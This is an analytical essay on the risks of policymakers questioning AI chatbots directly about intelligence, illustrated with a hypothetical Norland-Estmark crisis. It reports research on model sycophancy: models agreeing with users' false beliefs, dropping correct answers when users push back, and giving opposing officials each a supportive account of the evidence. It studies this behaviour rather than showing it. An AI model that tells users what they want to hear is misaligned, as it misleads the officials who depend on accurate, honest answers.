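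Speed matters more for some requests than others. Suppose the adviser has a call with Estmark's defence minister in 30 minutes and wants to know how many Norland brigades are at the border. The answer will be nearly worthless after the call, so a system that finds the latest recorded count in seconds serves her better than an analyst who replies in an hour.

The harm a wrong fact does depends on how the customer uses it. A wrong brigade number may only embarrass her. But in a letter to the White House in October 2026, two senior House Democrats cited a near-miss in which the US military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports their claim that it "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The Korea Times describes the case as an AI-assisted intelligence error. The lawmakers are political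 opponents of the president, and their letter does not establish how the mistake happened, but a ship's identity is clearly worth checking twice before anyone boards it.

Before using the brigade count, the adviser can ask an analyst whether it is the right thing to ask about. The analyst might reply that blood supplies would be more informative. A chatbot could make the same point, but Hersman warned that because models are designed to be helpful, their answers tend to hide gaps in their information.

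A policymaker may not know that she needs a warning, and a chatbot that waits for questions cannot warn her about Norland if she never thinks to ask. Automatic alerts can help with dangers that someone has already defined, such as a missile launch. But *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by SCSP and CETaS from April 2025, found that AI still struggled to predict unforeseen flashpoints reliably. Forecasting programs have improved greatly since then, but mostly on questions that tournament organisers wrote for them.

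A faster warning is more useful only if it lets the customer do something that a slower one would not. If evacuating the American embassy in Estmark takes 36 hours, warnings 60 and 50 hours before an attack are about equally useful for that purpose, while one at 30 hours comes too late. The analyst needs to learn from the adviser how long the evacuation takes, which is a reason for them to talk.

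They also need to agree on how likely an attack must be before she acts. Suppose being caught unprepared would do ten times as much harm as reinforcing Estmark, and reinforcement would prevent all of that harm. She should then reinforce whenever the chance of invasion is above 10 per cent. ODNI's term for 10 per cent is "very unlikely", so an adviser who waited for the word "likely" would wait far too long. This calculation leaves out the harm done by repeated false alarms, which may lead Estmark to stop listening. She can usefully ask the analyst what they should see by tomorrow if the warning is right, and what would make him withdraw it.

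Speed matters least for a judgement of Norland's intentions, but an error can be very costly, because the government may build weeks of diplomacy on it and become reluctant to reverse course. The adviser might ask the analyst:

- Who disagrees with you, and what do they know that you don't?
- How far would your view change if the colonel were lying?
- What did you doubt but leave out of the paper?

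A document contains answers to these questions only if its author anticipated them. A chatbot will produce an answer to any of them, but its account of the analyst's doubts will be a guess if nobody wrote them down. The analyst was there, and she can go back to the officer who handled the colonel or admit that she doesn't know. She may misremember, as the pilots did in the cockpit experiments, so her answers are better if she has her notes in front of her.

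The Cipher Brief's essay on the speed of intelligence describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system and receives a "validated assessment" in the 30 minutes before a meeting. But if he asks how Norland would respond to an offer he has just thought of, nobody will have had time to validate the reply.

### Answers that agree with the asker

Language models often give answers that match the user's stated or implied views, a tendency called sycophancy. In a 2025 experiment cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting answers that changed from right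 to wrong after the user stated a false belief. Without step-by-step reasoning, the highest rate among three models was 12.1 per cent, for DeepSeek. The size of the problem thus depends heavily on the model, the questions and how researchers measure it.

Experiments summarised in *SWAY* (2026) found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when they wrote in the first person. The adviser should therefore type "What explains Norland's troop movements?" instead of "I think Norland is bluffing". Pressing for a different answer is also risky. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies in which models changed correct answers when users wrongly objected, then compounded the error in later replies.

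Careful wording cannot remove every cue to an adviser's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An assistant that remembers the adviser's past questions might lean towards her views even when her current question is neutral. The paper notes that agreement is often warranted because the user may be right, and its measure is meant to exclude those cases.

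Developers may be able to reduce sycophancy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it to a small number of attention heads, model components that carry information between parts of a text. Switching off these heads reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. A government could test this change on models it runs itself, but an official could not make it in a commercial chatbot.

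Sycophancy makes a tool's agreement weaker evidence but does not affect its disagreement in the same way. Suppose an official expects Norland to be holding an exercise but, before asking the tool, thinks the evidence makes an invasion equally likely. When asked neutrally, the tool answers "exercise" 90 per cent of the time if Norland is exercising and 30 per cent of the time if it is about to invade. Once the official reveals his expectation, the tool automatically agrees with him half the time and otherwise answers as before.

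| Tool's answer | Chance of an exercise, neutral tool | Chance of an exercise, sycophantic tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Exercise" | 75% | 59% |
| "Invasion" | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A sycophantic tool's agreement should barely raise a policymaker's confidence, because the tool would often have agreed even if he were wrong. But if it contradicts him, he should take the answer as seriously as he would from a neutral tool.

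*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Other studies, cited in *SWAY*, found that such models made users more confident in their views without necessarily making those views more accurate. An official's impression that a chatbot is fair is therefore poor evidence that it is.

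### Dissent and conflicting answers

If two officials with opposite views question the same sycophantic tool, both may go into Wednesday's meeting believing that it supports them. In the example above, the tool's honest answer supports one official, but about half the time it gives the second official a supportive answer too. Both will then think that the evidence is on their side.

In small tests, AlgorithmWatch found that a chatbot's account of the evidence sometimes changed with the email it was answering. It asked the chatbot to reply to two German politicians, one centre-left and one centre-right, who each wanted to know what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports". The first reply favoured strong regulation and the second favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence. The two emails also stated opposite opinions, so the test cannot separate the effect of the politician's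 name from that of the stated view. AlgorithmWatch stresses that some answers did not change.

In a second test, the researchers attributed an argument for nuclear power to an economic institute, and a model rated its strength at 0.78. When they attributed the same words to a foundation that opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58 because the model judged the attribution implausible. An analyst might instead give the argument more weight, since people who argue against their own interest have less reason to mislead. If Norland's state newspaper admitted that reservists were refusing to report, a chatbot might discount the admission as out of character when it deserved extra attention. The chatbot could also be right to suspect that the story was planted, so an analyst would check how the article came to be published.

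Even when AI gives every policymaker the same answer, that answer may leave out dissent. A short summary of an estimate may include the main judgement but omit the footnote in which one agency objected. AlgorithmWatch says senior officials could also mistake similar chatbot answers for consensus. Human colleagues are more likely to object. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) summarises research in which people on an internet forum often told questioners they were at fault, while models tended to reassure them.

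Officials could reduce these risks by asking the tool several differently worded questions, as German federal guidelines advise. An agency that supplied the tool could go further by attaching every recorded dissent to the judgement it concerns, and by comparing the answers that different officials received. Comparing answers requires records of them. The House Democrats who wrote to Trump argue that the law requires the White House to keep its prompts and chatbot replies as presidential records. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI exchanges that inform a decision, but each agency decides which exchanges those are.

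### How much direct access changes

Defenders of direct access can reply that none of this is new. Policymakers already read raw cables, telephone their favourite experts and press analysts for the answers they want, and aides have long flattered ministers. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, calls mistrust between decision-makers and intelligence services a long-standing problem and suggests that AI could help reduce it. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, in The Cipher Brief, notes that in fast-moving crises analysts already skip the formal cycle and talk to policymakers continuously, as they did for 25 years in counterterrorism.

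The reply is largely right, and it is a good argument against banning officials from asking. A ban would also be hard to enforce when the user and his staff disagree about what counts as official use, as in Wildberger's ministry. AI mostly changes the number of questions an official can ask. An adviser might telephone an analyst twice in a day, but she can put 40 questions to a chatbot in an evening, and no colleague will notice that she assumed an invasion in the last 30.

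Chatbots differ from raw cables in more than scale, because they may give each official a different text, shaped by that official's questions. Officials who disagree about a cable can examine the same text together. The counterterrorism experience is also only partly reassuring, because officials there were in continuous conversation with analysts, who could refuse to go further than the evidence and could tell one official what another had asked. An agency can preserve some of these benefits if its own tool shows the analysts' recorded judgement before any generated text and sends questions that the judgement does not cover to the analyst on duty.
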